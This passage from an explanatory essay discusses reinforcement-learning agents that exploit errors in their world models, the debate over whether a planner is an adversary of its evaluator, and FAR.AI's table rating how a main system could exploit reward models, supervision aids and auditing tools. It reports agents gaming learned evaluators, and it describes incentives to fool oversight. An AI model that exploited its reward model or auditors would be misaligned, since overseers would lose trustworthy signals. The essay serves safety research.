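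Online learning comes closer to the biological result. When a model error greatly raises predicted return, the policy is drawn to the states where the model is wrong, and the data it collects there helps correct the error. A strong selfish gene similarly helps bring about its own suppression. Errors that make good routes look bad aren't corrected this way, because the policy avoids those routes. Offline learning lacks this correction because the policy collects no new data.

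Scott and West's comparison still applies despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on reproduction. A restraint is worth having only if it does less harm than it prevents. Under natural selection this comparison happens automatically, but designers have to make it by testing. When λ was too high, the walking robot barely moved, so its restraint did more harm than it prevented. The idea that removing the gain can be enough also still applies. Training pushes a policy toward higher reward, so an exploit that no longer increases reward should become less common, even though the policy could still carry it out.

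The conclusion that the majority usually prevails does not carry over to ensembles, although Kurutach and colleagues' 70% rule resembles a vote. The majority of genes prevails over a selfish one because they all benefit from suppressing it, and because a suppressor might arise at any of them. The models in an ensemble gain nothing from the outcome, and a larger majority does not protect against errors that they share.

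### Is the planner an adversary?

The comparison with selfish genes treats the policy as a part that can gain at the expense of the whole. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this is true of planning in general.

One side holds that a planner is in effect an adversary of whatever evaluates its plans. Suppose one part of an agent proposes plans, a value function scores them, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. If the value function overrates some plans, a wider search is more likely to find them, and a very wide search will favour plans that score well mainly because of the value function's errors. This can happen even if the planner has no hostile intention. *The Hammer and the Nuke*, an undated essay, extends the argument to artificial general intelligence and describes alignment as a problem of robustness against the AI's own optimisation.

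This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy may not help, because if it badly misestimates the errors for some plans, a wide search will tend to find those plans too. An uncertainty penalty has the same weakness wherever the ensemble underestimates the error.

The other side replies that this danger comes from a particular design, in which the planner pursues only a high score, and that a capable agent need not work that way. Someone choosing between three projects for next month might underrate one because they considered it in a bad mood. This is a small mistake, and they don't then search through every conceivable project for the one that would most distort their judgement. They use their judgement to pick a project that will succeed, not to produce a high rating. On this view, designers should avoid building one part that looks for flaws and another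 that defends against them, since the two would waste effort working against each other.

The two sides largely agree about what an unlimited search for high scores would do, but they disagree about whether a capable agent has to run one.

The experiments on world models support the first view for agents that train only on predicted return. No part of the Doom agent had the task of finding errors in the world model, but its policy learned to stop the monsters from firing. The humanoid's policy found that a certain pose made a box jump into its hand. These cases also weaken one version of the reply, because they show that an agent can exploit errors without looking for them. The edge-of-reach result matches the argument about value functions even more closely, because the policy moved towards states that the critic overrated although the model of the environment was perfect.

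However, all these agents have the design that the second side advises against, so their failures don't show that every capable planner would behave the same way. Some evidence suggests that a narrower search helps. Spieler and Behnke's planner, which made only small changes to a few proposals, showed little sign of exploitation on the one task where they checked, and it did worse in some environments when it optimised harder. But a narrow search can miss good plans, and even a small search can go wrong, as the hundred-plan example showed. The experiments don't test the larger claim that an agent could pursue a real outcome without treating its own evaluation as the target.

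### Main systems and helper systems

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, made a related argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning AI use a main system that acts in the world and helper systems that train or check it, such as a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. If the main system can exploit a helper, the plan may fail.

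The essay separates the main system's ability to exploit a helper from its incentive to do so. The ratings are the organisation's own judgements.

| How developers use the helper | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned reward model trains the main system | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people to supervise the main system | Medium | High | High |
| The main system imitates demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
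| A model trained by imitation improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| A tool audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to exploit the helper is strong when the helper's output is the training signal, because exploiting it directly improves the main system's score. An auditing tool provides no training signal, but its results create some incentive if developers use them to decide which training runs to stop. The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on computing power and on how much information it has about the helper, from a general idea of its methods to full access to its weights.

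The essay cites an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, to show that strong performance does not make a system hard to exploit. Researchers used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo to train an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The essay puts the chance of solving this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance of never solving it at 35%.

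A world model that supplies a policy's training signal has the same role as the reward model in the first row of the table. The policy often has good access to the world model. The Doom policy could read the model's hidden state, and Kurutach and colleagues' plain method adjusted the policy using the model's derivatives. The Doom policy was also tiny compared with the model it exploited, which supports the essay's point that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process".

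The idea that an exploitable helper makes the whole plan fail has less support. WoVR's video model sometimes showed successes that would not have happened, but training in it still made the robot policy much more successful. FAR.AI itself favours research on "fault tolerant" methods, which would work even with vulnerable helpers. Short rollouts and regular model updates fit that description because they limit the damage from errors without requiring a model that can't be exploited.

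These methods worked in settings where researchers could measure the real outcome. According to the essay, people can correct a reward model during training only if they notice its mistakes faster than the main system learns to exploit them. World models are corrected with real data. Although the humanoid's exploits were easy to see, correcting its model still took seven rounds of data collection.
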